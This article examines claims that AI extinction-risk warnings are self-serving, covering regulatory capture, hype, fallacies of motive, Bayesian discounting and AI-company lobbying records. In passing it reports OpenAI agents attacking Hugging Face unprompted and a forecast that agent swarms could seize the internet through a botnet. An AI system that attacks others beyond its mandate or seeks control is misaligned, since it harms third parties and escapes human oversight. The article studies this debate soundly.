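# Accusations that AI risk warnings are self-serving: regulatory capture, hype and TESCREAL

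## What an accusation about motive says and what it can prove

AI extinction risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence kills all humans or permanently takes control from them. Heads of AI companies, university researchers, nonprofit organisations and former company employees have all warned of it. Since 2023, critics have responded to many of them by questioning their motives, saying they want rules to shut out competitors, are advertising their products through fear, or are acting on an ideology. The AI researchers Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun made such accusations early on, and the President of the United States did so in September 2026.

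Much of the early argument was about two public statements from 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on threats to humanity, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). This open letter called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. It drew 31,810 signatures, and The Decoder, a technology news site, named Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus among the signatories. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that ranked "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It committed its signatories to nothing specific, unlike the March letter,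 which would have stopped a particular activity on a particular date. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the heads of three leading companies (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic), as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists. Leaders of Meta did not sign.

The dispute intensified again in September 2026. On the 8th Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in a series of posts on X. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, which aims to make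 AI systems do what people intend, replied that Coxon was correct, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. On the 12th Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower improvement of AI models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He proposed outside evaluators inside every leading company, then common limits among companies in democracies, then talks with authoritarian governments. Altman and Musk responded favourably. On the 14th President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and spoke of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, according to ABC News in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

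### Five different claims

People who call a warning self-serving may mean any of five things, and each needs its own evidence.

Accusers may mean that the speaker is lying when he tells the public AI could kill everyone. The words "hoax" and "psyop" both suggest this. Basu reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) that Trump's adviser David Sacks and his podcast co-hosts called the September alarm a "psyop" and tied it to the elections and to competition from open-source AI. Internal messages, board papers or testimony under oath could support the charge if they showed that the speaker says something different in private. Personal sacrifices are evidence against it. For example, Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, as Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026). Continuing to build AI is weaker evidence of lying than it seems, because someone can fear the technology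 and still work on it if he expects others to build it anyway, and to build it worse. Amodei gives roughly this account of himself.

A milder charge is that the speaker is sincere but his interests have biased his judgement. Private messages cannot settle this, because a sincere but biased person says the same things in private as in public. Better evidence is whether he held the belief before he had the stake, and whether people with the same expertise but different stakes agree with him. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he was working on AI's risks by 2016, long before Anthropic existed. If so, Anthropic's valuation did not cause his concern,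 but it may still have biased him towards a more convenient belief, that a careful company should keep building at the frontier.

Critics may also accept that the speaker is sincere and has good judgement, but say that other people profit from the warning. The economist Bruce Yandle used the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" for this kind of coalition, in which moral campaigners and firms with something to gain support the same rule. The speaker's state of mind hardly matters to this accusation. The relevant records show who paid for the warning, who repeated it and who used it in lobbying. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story run by ABC News, described Coxon's case this way, saying that the companies saw in his post a chance to present themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed fresh capital. That could be true even if everything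 Coxon said was correct.

A warning may also benefit the speaker even if he did not make it for that reason. Comparing sales, investment and share prices before and after the warning would show whether he benefited. If he did, the next question is whether he foresaw the benefit and acted on it. The first market evidence, from September, was mixed at best on whether the speaker benefits. ABC News reported that stocks slipped on the Monday after Amodei's essay because a slower build-out would mean less demand for chips and data-centre materials. Anthropic had no listed shares, so the fall does not show how the essay affected the company's own prospects.

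The last claim is that the speaker is sincere and gains nothing, but adopted the belief from a closed group in which everyone already held it. Critics who call parts of the AI safety movement a cult usually mean something like this. It would help to know whether people with other training reach the same view independently, whether members who doubt it lose jobs, grants or friends, and how many of the people giving warnings learned to worry from the same few writers. Sacks's other phrase, the "Doomer Industrial Complex", combines this claim with one about money, since it describes a network that is both like-minded and well funded.

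Some of these accusations cannot be true of the same person at the same time. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant it as a comment on their business sense. But if the rules would ruin the companies, the companies are not asking for them out of greed. Regulatory capture means that rules meant to serve the public instead serve the regulated industry or its largest firms, so anyone who accuses the companies of seeking it must assume that the rules would benefit them.

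### When a motive is a fair objection

Logic textbooks warn against the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim true or false by where it came from instead of by the evidence for it. *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement, 2002) gives the example of a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study found that voters would otherwise reject her. Her motive does not show that the position is wrong, and losing campaign donations over it would not show that it was right. The same reasoning applies to anyone who treats Coxon's lost shares as evidence about superintelligence.

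Klement is mainly interested in the exceptions. The origin of a belief can support it: if someone formed it by a reliable process, such as looking at a nearby object in daylight, it is probably true. Using a belief's origin to show that it is false is much harder. A magic eight-ball, the toy that gives random answers, is unreliable, but its answers to yes-or-no questions are right half the time, so learning that a belief came from one is no reason to think it false. The origin would be a reason only if the process were "anti-reliable", producing false beliefs much more often than true ones, and Klement thinks such processes are rare.

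He also describes a kind of argument, common in the AI debate, which concludes that a belief is true because its truth best explains why certain people hold it. When Mills describes Coxon as one of several people who have seen AI's peak capabilities up close and are now warning about them, a reader will naturally infer that they must have seen evidence of danger. A critic can bring up money or group pressure here without committing a fallacy, because either could be a rival explanation for why these people believe what they do. If the critic's explanation is better, the argument fails, but whether AI is dangerous remains as open as it was before anyone made the argument.

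A related term is *ad hominem*, an argument against the person. *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (Walton, 2010) sets out the circumstantial version in steps. A person argues for a conclusion, but his own actions or circumstances commit him to the opposite. This puts his sincerity in question, so his argument loses some or all of its plausibility. Applied to Amodei, the argument is that he says companies are advancing AI too fast while running one of the fastest, so we should trust him less. Walton says a fair critic has to establish (1) whether the inconsistency is real, (2) whether the speaker can explain it, (3) whether his argument depends on his credibility, and (4) whether the critic is concluding only that the speaker's credibility is in doubt or that his claim is false. In Walton's example, a parent who smokes tells a child not to. The child can fairly question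 the parent's sincerity, but that has no bearing on whether smoking damages the lungs, and the parent can reply that nicotine is addictive. Amodei similarly explains his apparent inconsistency by saying that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and that Anthropic has looked for a middle way.

An accusation of profit is slightly different, although people often use the same name for it. Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, call it the bias type. It is nearly the reverse of the circumstantial type, because the critic complains that the speaker's words fit his interests too well. They imagine Wilma, a coal company board member, joining a discussion of acid rain. If she says the problem is exaggerated, critics can accuse her of protecting her company, and if she says it is serious, they can call her a hypocrite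 for working there. An AI executive faces much the same problem. If he calls AI safe, critics can say he is selling it. If he calls it dangerous, they can say he should stop making it, or that he is still selling it because fear is good advertising. Krabbe and Walton do not conclude that the objection to Wilma is a fallacy. It shifts the burden onto her, and she must have some way to meet it, for instance by citing an independent agency's investigation. Woods, in *Lightening up on the Ad Hominem*, likewise finds no logical mistake in doubting an arguer's good faith as long as the doubt is provisional. Amodei's outside evaluators could serve the same purpose as Wilma's independent agency, provided that they can publish what they find.

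Walton's question about whether the argument depends on the speaker's credibility matters most in practice. *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* draws a similar distinction, pointing out that someone who doubts a statement resting on a speaker's word is answering a statement, not an argument. Amodei's essay contains some claims that depend on his credibility and some that don't. Outsiders can examine what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, and he cites an investigation of it by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He also worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That is a forecast, and readers who have never seen the companies' unreleased models have to take much of it on trust. His interest is a fair reason to discount the forecast but has no bearing on the incident. Still, an interested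 speaker chooses which checkable facts to report, so readers have reason to look for what he left out.

### How much to discount

How much to discount a warning depends on how much more probable the warning is if the danger is real than if it is not. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio, and critics seldom give it. Suppose someone starts out thinking a danger has a 10% chance of being real, which is odds of 1 to 9. Under Bayes' rule, she should multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio of whatever she hears.

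| Who warns | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Probability of danger after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested expert | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 40% |
| Expert who gains by warning | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | about 14% |
| Someone who warns either way | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 10% |
| Expert who loses by warning | 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | about 53% |

Suppose the danger is real in 100 of 1,000 such situations. The disinterested expert warns in 60 of those 100 and in 90 of the other 900, so 60 of her 150 warnings are true. The expert who stands to gain from a warning issues one in 90 of the real cases and 540 of the false ones, so only 90 of his 630 warnings are true. These figures are illustrative, not estimates of any actual person's honesty.

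Suppose our listener took the expert to be disinterested, moved to 40%, and then learned that he owns shares. She should drop to about 14%. This only corrects for the excess weight she gave his warning, though it feels like finding evidence against the danger. Discrediting him further cannot take her below the 10% she began with. For that, she would need a speaker who is *more* likely to warn when there is no danger, which is Klement's anti-reliable source. If the chance of a warning is 0.3 when the danger is real and 0.6 when it is not, a warning lowers her estimate to about 5%. An AI company could be such a source if fear of regulators and lawsuits would keep it quiet about a product it thought dangerous, and only a company that thought its product harmless would advertise the danger. A critic who wants warnings to count against AI risk has to defend that account, and evidence that the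 company profits from attention is not enough.

The five claims affect this calculation differently. If the speaker would say the same thing whatever he believed, his ratio falls to 1. If he is biased, it lies between 1 and 6. If other people merely profit from what he says, or if he profits without having meant to, it stays at 6 and the listener should not discount his warning. Membership of a closed group matters mainly when there are several speakers. Two disinterested experts who reached their views separately multiply the odds by 36, which raises the listener's probability from 10% to 80%. If the second expert learned the view from the first, it should stay at 40%. Much of the weight of the 2023 signatures therefore depends on how many signatories reached their views independently.

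### How people judge the motives of opponents

Real audiences do not calculate like this. Yap's *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* argues that biases, especially unconscious ones, can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant. Psychologists have studied how readily people see bad motives in those they disagree with, and how an allegation of bad motives affects belief.

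Glenn Reeder and colleagues, in *On Attributing Negative Motives to Others Who Disagree With Our Opinions* (2005), asked people about the motives behind positions on the Iraq war, abortion and same-sex marriage. Participants tended to see worse motives, including self-interest, in people whose position they rejected. A person's own opinion thus predicts what motives they will see in others, which is a reason to be wary of first impressions. Participants could still have been right in any given case, since some people do take positions out of self-interest.

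Adam Waytz, Liane Young and Jeremy Ginges found a related pattern on a larger scale in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict* (2014). Across five studies with 661 American Democrats and Republicans, 995 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians, people attributed their own side's part in a conflict more to love of their group than to hatred of the other, and the other side's part more to hatred than to love. In the fifth study, the bias shrank when the researchers offered Democrats and Republicans money for judging the opposing party accurately, so at least some of it comes from people not trying very hard to be right. The finding may not carry over to a technology company, where the motives in question are greed and conviction rather than love and hate between hostile groups.

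*The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted by scientists* (2018), by Ralph Barnes and colleagues, reports two experiments on how such attacks affect belief. The first gave scientific claims to 439 college students, and the second to 199 adults. Each claim came with an attack on its evidence, on the scientist who made it, or on both. Attacks on the scientist could lower belief as much as attacks on the evidence, and an allegation of a conflict of interest lowered it about as much as an allegation of outright fraud. Some drop is reasonable, because a reader who cannot check a study is relying on the scientist's word. Treating a conflict of interest like fraud is harder to defend, because fabricated data support nothing, whereas a scientist with a financial stake may still have run a good experiment.

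None of these studies tested disputes about AI. If the same habits affect those disputes, they will affect every side, including people who take the warnings seriously and see only a sales pitch when Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes AI chips, calls the risks overblown.

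## The regulatory capture accusation

People who sincerely want to protect the public can help bring about regulatory capture, which need not involve bribery or even bad faith. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explains how. Yandle began reviewing proposed regulations for the US government in 1976 and was surprised to find that companies did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared losing them. His example was the laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they remove legal competition for the day.

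The theory doesn't address whether the Baptists are right about drink. Susan Dudley's *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) extends it to deregulation, since firms that want fewer rules also benefit when someone else makes a principled case for deregulation. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called his own theory "perhaps novel but crude". One difficulty in applying it to AI is telling a bootlegger from a Baptist who happens to profit.

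The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen brought the pair into the AI debate in June 2023, a week after the one-sentence extinction statement. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, his Baptists are true believers, and his bootleggers are opportunists who stand to profit from rules that keep out competitors. The essay, which his firm a16z published, predicts that the bootleggers will win, as he thinks the big banks did when Congress tightened banking law in 2010. He says that researchers and activists whose employers pay them to "foster AI panic" are probably bootleggers too. This stretches Yandle's term, because a bootlegger profits from the rule itself, whereas a safety researcher's salary depends on donors staying worried and might end if a rule solved the problem.

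In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open source. According to Business Insider, he said lobbyists had used this fear to argue for laws that would badly damage open-source developers. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he accepted that some people who spread such fears are sincere, but he thought large companies could use licensing and reporting rules to "pull up the ladder". He also saw incentives for nonprofits to spread these fears, since they raise money to fight the dangers they describe, and for individuals, who earn speaking fees.

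Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made his accusation on X on 29 October, in reply to Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute. Tegmark had written that "snark and corporate lobbying alone" could not refute the arguments for extinction risk, DailyAI reported. LeCun replied that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were the ones lobbying, and that they were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", as quoted in Tangermann's *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*. He complained that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open AI research, according to the fuller text copied into *Regulate Us!*, a forum thread. LeCun thought the academics were wrong and called their campaigns fear-mongering, but he did not accuse them of seeking regulatory capture, which makes them the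 Baptists in Yandle's terms and the chief executives the bootleggers.

Two years later the accusation came from the White House. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had published an essay describing himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). David Sacks, then President Trump's AI "czar", responded that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Amodei also rejected it, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).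 Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026.

Critics of corporate power make a related accusation from the opposite political direction. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, Stoller (2026) wrote that AI executives had "engineered a slow-motion panic" while Anthropic prepared to sell shares at a valuation in the trillions. He granted that the technology was improving and that some dangerous events had happened. Sacks fears that the warnings will produce too much regulation, while Stoller worries that the companies will decide what it contains.

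Stated as an argument, the accusation has three steps:

1. Large AI firms gain from rules that burden their rivals.
2. They spread fear of extinction to obtain such rules.
3. Therefore the fear should be dismissed.

### Which rules favour large firms

Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $10 million a year in testing, paperwork and legal advice. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year at that rate. A firm of that size would pay about 15 cents for every $1,000 of revenue, while a start-up earning $20 million a year would pay $500. The large firm would still rather not pay, but it may gain overall if the law drives the start-up out of business.

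A size threshold reverses this effect. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, places its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. If the $10 million cost fell only on those firms, the start-up would pay nothing and a firm just above the revenue threshold would pay 2% of its revenue, which would put large firms at a slight disadvantage. Ng's Senate statement recommends a similar design, in which requirements grow as a product reaches more people, because organisations with many users can usually afford to comply.

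| Rule | Firm earning $68 billion a year | Start-up earning $20 million a year | Likely winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million duty on every developer | 0.015% of revenue | 50% of revenue | Large firm |
| Same duty above $500 million in revenue | 0.015% of revenue | Nothing | Start-up, slightly |
| Licence needed before release | Can sell its older models while it waits | May run out of money while it waits | Large firm |
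| Limits on open-weight models | Little effect if its models are closed | Severe if it releases open weights | Closed developers |

Licensing can hurt a newcomer even if the application is free. If a start-up spends $5 million a month and its only product waits six months for approval, the delay costs it $30 million. An exemption for small developers would remove this problem too, but not for a newcomer trying to build a model as powerful as the leaders'. Such a newcomer already needs so much money for computing that a fixed compliance cost of $10 million would seldom keep it out.

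Limits on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are the accusers' best case. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot recall it or see how they use it, so a rule requiring recall or monitoring would amount to a ban, however much the developer spent on compliance. Companies that sell access to closed models would gain, because cheap open models limit what they can charge, and Stoller notes that they face fierce competition from Chinese open models. The Washington Examiner's 2026 opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* identifies open-source restrictions as the first pillar of Amodei's safety proposals and compares them to drug companies designing an approval process that keeps generic drugs off the market. The comparison is fair about who would benefit, but it leaves out that open models might carry a danger that closed ones do not, since nobody can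 withdraw them after discovering a fault.

Fortune (2026) answered Sacks by pointing out that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but an industry can thrive with only a few firms in it, which is the outcome Ng and LeCun fear.

### What the companies have lobbied for

If AI companies were using fear to obtain strict rules, we would expect their lobbyists to ask for strict rules. Altman did ask for some in May 2023, when he told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. A month later *Time* magazine reported, from documents it had obtained, that OpenAI had pressed European officials to weaken the EU's AI Act. The Act places heavy obligations on "high-risk" systems, and OpenAI argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not high-risk in themselves. The text that the European Parliament approved that June left out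 the wording OpenAI had opposed. The European documents show a company asking for less regulation, as most companies do, though a determined critic can fit both positions into one strategy, in which OpenAI wanted licences to stop newcomers and exemptions for itself.

The clearest test came in California in 2024, when safety advocates supported an AI bill and most of the companies accused of seeking regulation for their own gain opposed it. SB 1047 would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to train to guard against catastrophic harm, and it would have let the state sue them. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, co-sponsored the bill, and Hinton and Bengio supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm opposed it. Anthropic first asked legislators to weaken it, partly by removing the state's power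 to act before any harm occurred. After legislators made many of the changes, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk, who owned the rival AI company xAI, backed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

SB 53 replaced much of this with requirements to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025. OpenAI did not, and asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Anthropic's support is only modest evidence of good faith, because the law mostly required what the company was already doing. It is also weak evidence of an attempt to shut out rivals, given the revenue threshold. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* describes the law as "relatively light touch" and criticises Amodei for seeking transparency first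 and binding rules later, even though his own warnings imply there is little time.

The AI industry has since funded both sides of the regulation debate in American elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums), launched in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It opposes candidates who favour strict state regulation of AI. Meta set up its own super PACs. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. The accusers can fairly say that an AI company is funding pro-regulation politics, but by these figures AI companies and their investors had committed at least five times as much to the other side.

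The leading companies changed their position in 2026, and their newer proposals fit the accusation better. In June OpenAI called for an international organisation that could help slow frontier development when needed, according to Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* describes Hassabis's July proposal for a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private, industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, every frontier model, open-weight or closed and from any country, would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. Amodei wanted a government agency, like the one that certifies aircraft, with power to block unsafe models.

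Hassabis's plan would give existing firms an obvious way to influence the body, because they would fund it and hold some of its seats. He proposed a board with an independent majority, which would help if the industry did not choose the independent members. Another commercial motive, the desire for predictability, may explain the plan's timing better than a wish to exclude rivals. In June the Trump administration had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. Companies that saw this have good reason to want written rules, even strict ones.

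In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to the report quoted in Merchant's (2026) *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*. Merchant called the bill "a bad joke". The Next Web reported that month, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that the government would have to prove the risk in court, that outside evaluators would need no licence, and that the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

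A company trying to keep out new competitors would not write that bill, because it puts so little in their way. A company trying to head off stricter laws might write it, and so might one that wanted stricter laws but believed Congress would pass nothing else. It is impossible to tell from the text alone which of these Anthropic was.

People who study AI policy also worry mostly about capture through weak rules. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence in the United States. Their main concern was that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen experts mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems governments consider at all, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, and ten mentioned the capture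 of academic research, for instance through funding. The interviews cannot measure how much influence companies have, but they suggest where to look for it. A company can shape a law by advising legislators about the danger, and extinction warnings may help it become the expert they consult, even if it then recommends mild rules.

There is much more evidence of companies weakening rules than of companies obtaining strict ones that exclude competitors. The effect of the strict 2026 proposals on rivals would depend on details such as thresholds, fees and the treatment of open weights. Rules could also be weak for closed models and strict for open ones, which would suit the leading closed developers best.

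### Why the fear could still be justified

Even a complete record of corporate scheming would not show that the danger is unreal, because dismissing a danger on the basis of who benefits from the warning is the genetic fallacy. Andreessen partly concedes this when he writes that it "isn't sufficient" to identify the actors and impugn their motives, and that bootleggers use the Baptists as cover "even when the Baptists are right". His separate argument against extinction risk, which needs its own answer regardless of who funded the warnings, is that AI is mathematics and code, has no goals, and will no more come alive than a toaster will.

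Ng also gives a reason that has nothing to do with motives. Using numbers he presents as hypothetical, he multiplies a 0.1% chance that a leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity by a 1% chance that other AI systems fail to detect or stop it and a 1% chance that it gains the means. The result is 1 in 10 million over a century. He chose 0.1% partly because AI systems already know that people want them to obey the law. That is harder to rely on since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face unprompted in July 2026. But this is the right kind of dispute to have, because evidence about AI can change the numbers.

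Hassabis replied to LeCun in a CNBC interview two days after the post. He denied seeking regulatory capture and named three kinds of risk: near-term harms such as misinformation, misuse by bad actors, and the longer-term problem of controlling very capable AI. He wanted discussion of regulation to begin well before "the eve of some of these dangerous things happening", according to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*. His denial is weak evidence by itself, since he is one of the accused. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives a better reply, which is that people with no company to protect, including Hinton and Bengio, give the same warning. LeCun's own wording allows for this, since people who only supply ammunition are not the ones who profit from it.

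The accusers have interests too. Andreessen and Sacks are venture capitalists, and Ng runs a fund that builds AI start-ups. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* suggests that Meta, which employed LeCun in 2023, may have hoped to make its open models a kind of operating system for AI and earn money from services built on them. The same article argues that a researcher of his standing could choose his employer, so his views were probably his own. His later career supports that, since he has kept defending open models after announcing in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to found AMI Labs (Longterm Wiki). In 2026 he compared limits on access to the most advanced models to banning the printing press, according to TechCentral.ie. But he now runs a company that Alexander values at $3 billion, and he promotes a project to train a shared model from which countries can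 build their own, which Belshaw (2026) describes in *On the importance of Open Source AI*. Restrictions on open weights could stop such a project. None of this makes him wrong about capture, but anyone who discounts Amodei's forecasts because he sells AI should also discount LeCun's reassurances.

The accusation holds up only as a claim about legislation. AI companies try to shape the rules that will bind them, usually to make them weaker, and some of the restrictions they support, especially those on open-weight models, would hurt their competitors. Legislators can respond to this without deciding whether Amodei or Hassabis is sincere. They can exempt small developers, keep the industry from choosing its own examiners, and require separate evidence of danger for any limit on open weights. These precautions would matter most if the warnings were true, because a captured regulator would then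 be responsible for preventing a catastrophe.

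## The hype and distraction accusations

A company could profit from frightening people even if no legislature acted, because a frightening product sounds like a powerful one. Part of this idea is older than ChatGPT. Vinsel (2021), in *You’re Doing It Wrong*, an essay on his own Medium site, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a technology's inflated claims and turns them into warnings. Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, gave as examples Shoshana Zuboff, author of *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, and *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 documentary in which former technology workers describe how social media manipulates its users. He thought both assumed that companies like Facebook can steer people as well as they tell advertisers they can. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, says the writer Cory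 Doctorow has a similar complaint about the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps offering investors.

Vinsel accused these critics of believing a sales pitch, which they could do in good faith. His accusation depends on the pitch being false. If Facebook really could control its users, Zuboff's warning would be correct. So anyone who applies the term to AI needs to argue that the technology is weaker than the warnings imply, and the attack on Hugging Face makes that harder.

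When Vinsel discussed criti-hype on a podcast for Vice, the introduction included AI in a list of things that people say could "ruin us all" when "they're selling something". This changes the accusation by making the person who gives the warning the seller. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the argument more carefully. Coxon had insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, answers that it can be both a sincere alarm and an advertisement, "intentional or not". AI companies need investors to believe they are selling the most powerful technology in history, and a system that could wipe out civilisation could presumably also handle routine work such as email.

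Proof of Coxon's sincerity would not refute Serazio, who grants that the speaker may be honest and the danger real. His claim is that warnings help the companies, which is an empirical question. Other critics worry more about how warnings affect everyone else's attention.

### Whether warnings make AI companies more valuable

The joke about email leaves out that customers want a system that does what they ask, not just a capable one. A warning about losing control of AI is good news only about capability, and it may also prompt governments to restrict the product. Suppose investors think a company has a 50% chance of building an AI worth $2 trillion and is otherwise worth nothing, so they value it at $1 trillion. A warning that raises the chance to 60% adds $200 billion. But if the warning also makes it possible that governments will impose rules that halve the AI's value, the gain shrinks,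 and it disappears once the chance of such rules reaches one in three. These numbers are invented, but they show that a warning could raise or lower a company's value.

The timing of the warnings looks suspicious, but Anthropic had been warning about AI for years, so some of its warnings were always going to fall close to its share offering. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, reported in June 2026 that in a single fortnight both companies had published warnings that AI was advancing too fast, released their most powerful models yet and filed confidential papers to sell shares to the public. Both chief executives were warning again in September, while their companies prepared to list. Anthropic published its prospectus, the document that describes a company to prospective shareholders, on 26 October, and its shares were due to start trading on 19 November.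 Timing would be better evidence of self-interest if Anthropic had been quiet before it needed the money, or became quiet afterwards.

According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside Anthropic share this concern. It also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Much of the section covers ordinary business matters, such as computing contracts and a court fight with the Pentagon. A company that hides a known risk from investors also risks being sued, so Anthropic's lawyers would want the warning included whether or not it helped sell shares.

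Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes extinction risk very seriously, complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the prospectus plays the danger down, mentioning it only briefly and trying to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. He also reads the company's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that does the work of building better AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, Anthropic is selling investors the capability it warns the public about, but it discloses the danger to them as a liability.

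Anthropic did not treat Coxon's resignation as free publicity either. A spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", and City AM's headline, *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, presents the episode as a nuisance for the share offering. Warnings may have hurt the company more directly in June, when some technologists blamed Anthropic's own statements for the export-control order that froze its newest models.

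Serazio's research on advertising also fits poorly with his argument. He studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The commercials he describes offer help with book clubs, children's fan letters and eulogies. So AI companies' commercials mostly sell convenience. Fear could still work on investors, who are a different audience from television viewers.

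A company that only wanted to look powerful would avoid slowing its own work. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press in September that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, ABC News reported. A pause delays the next product, so it counts against the hype theory, though a short pause causes little delay and the claim comes from OpenAI itself. There is less evidence of this kind for Anthropic. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive sign that the company was reining in its own development.

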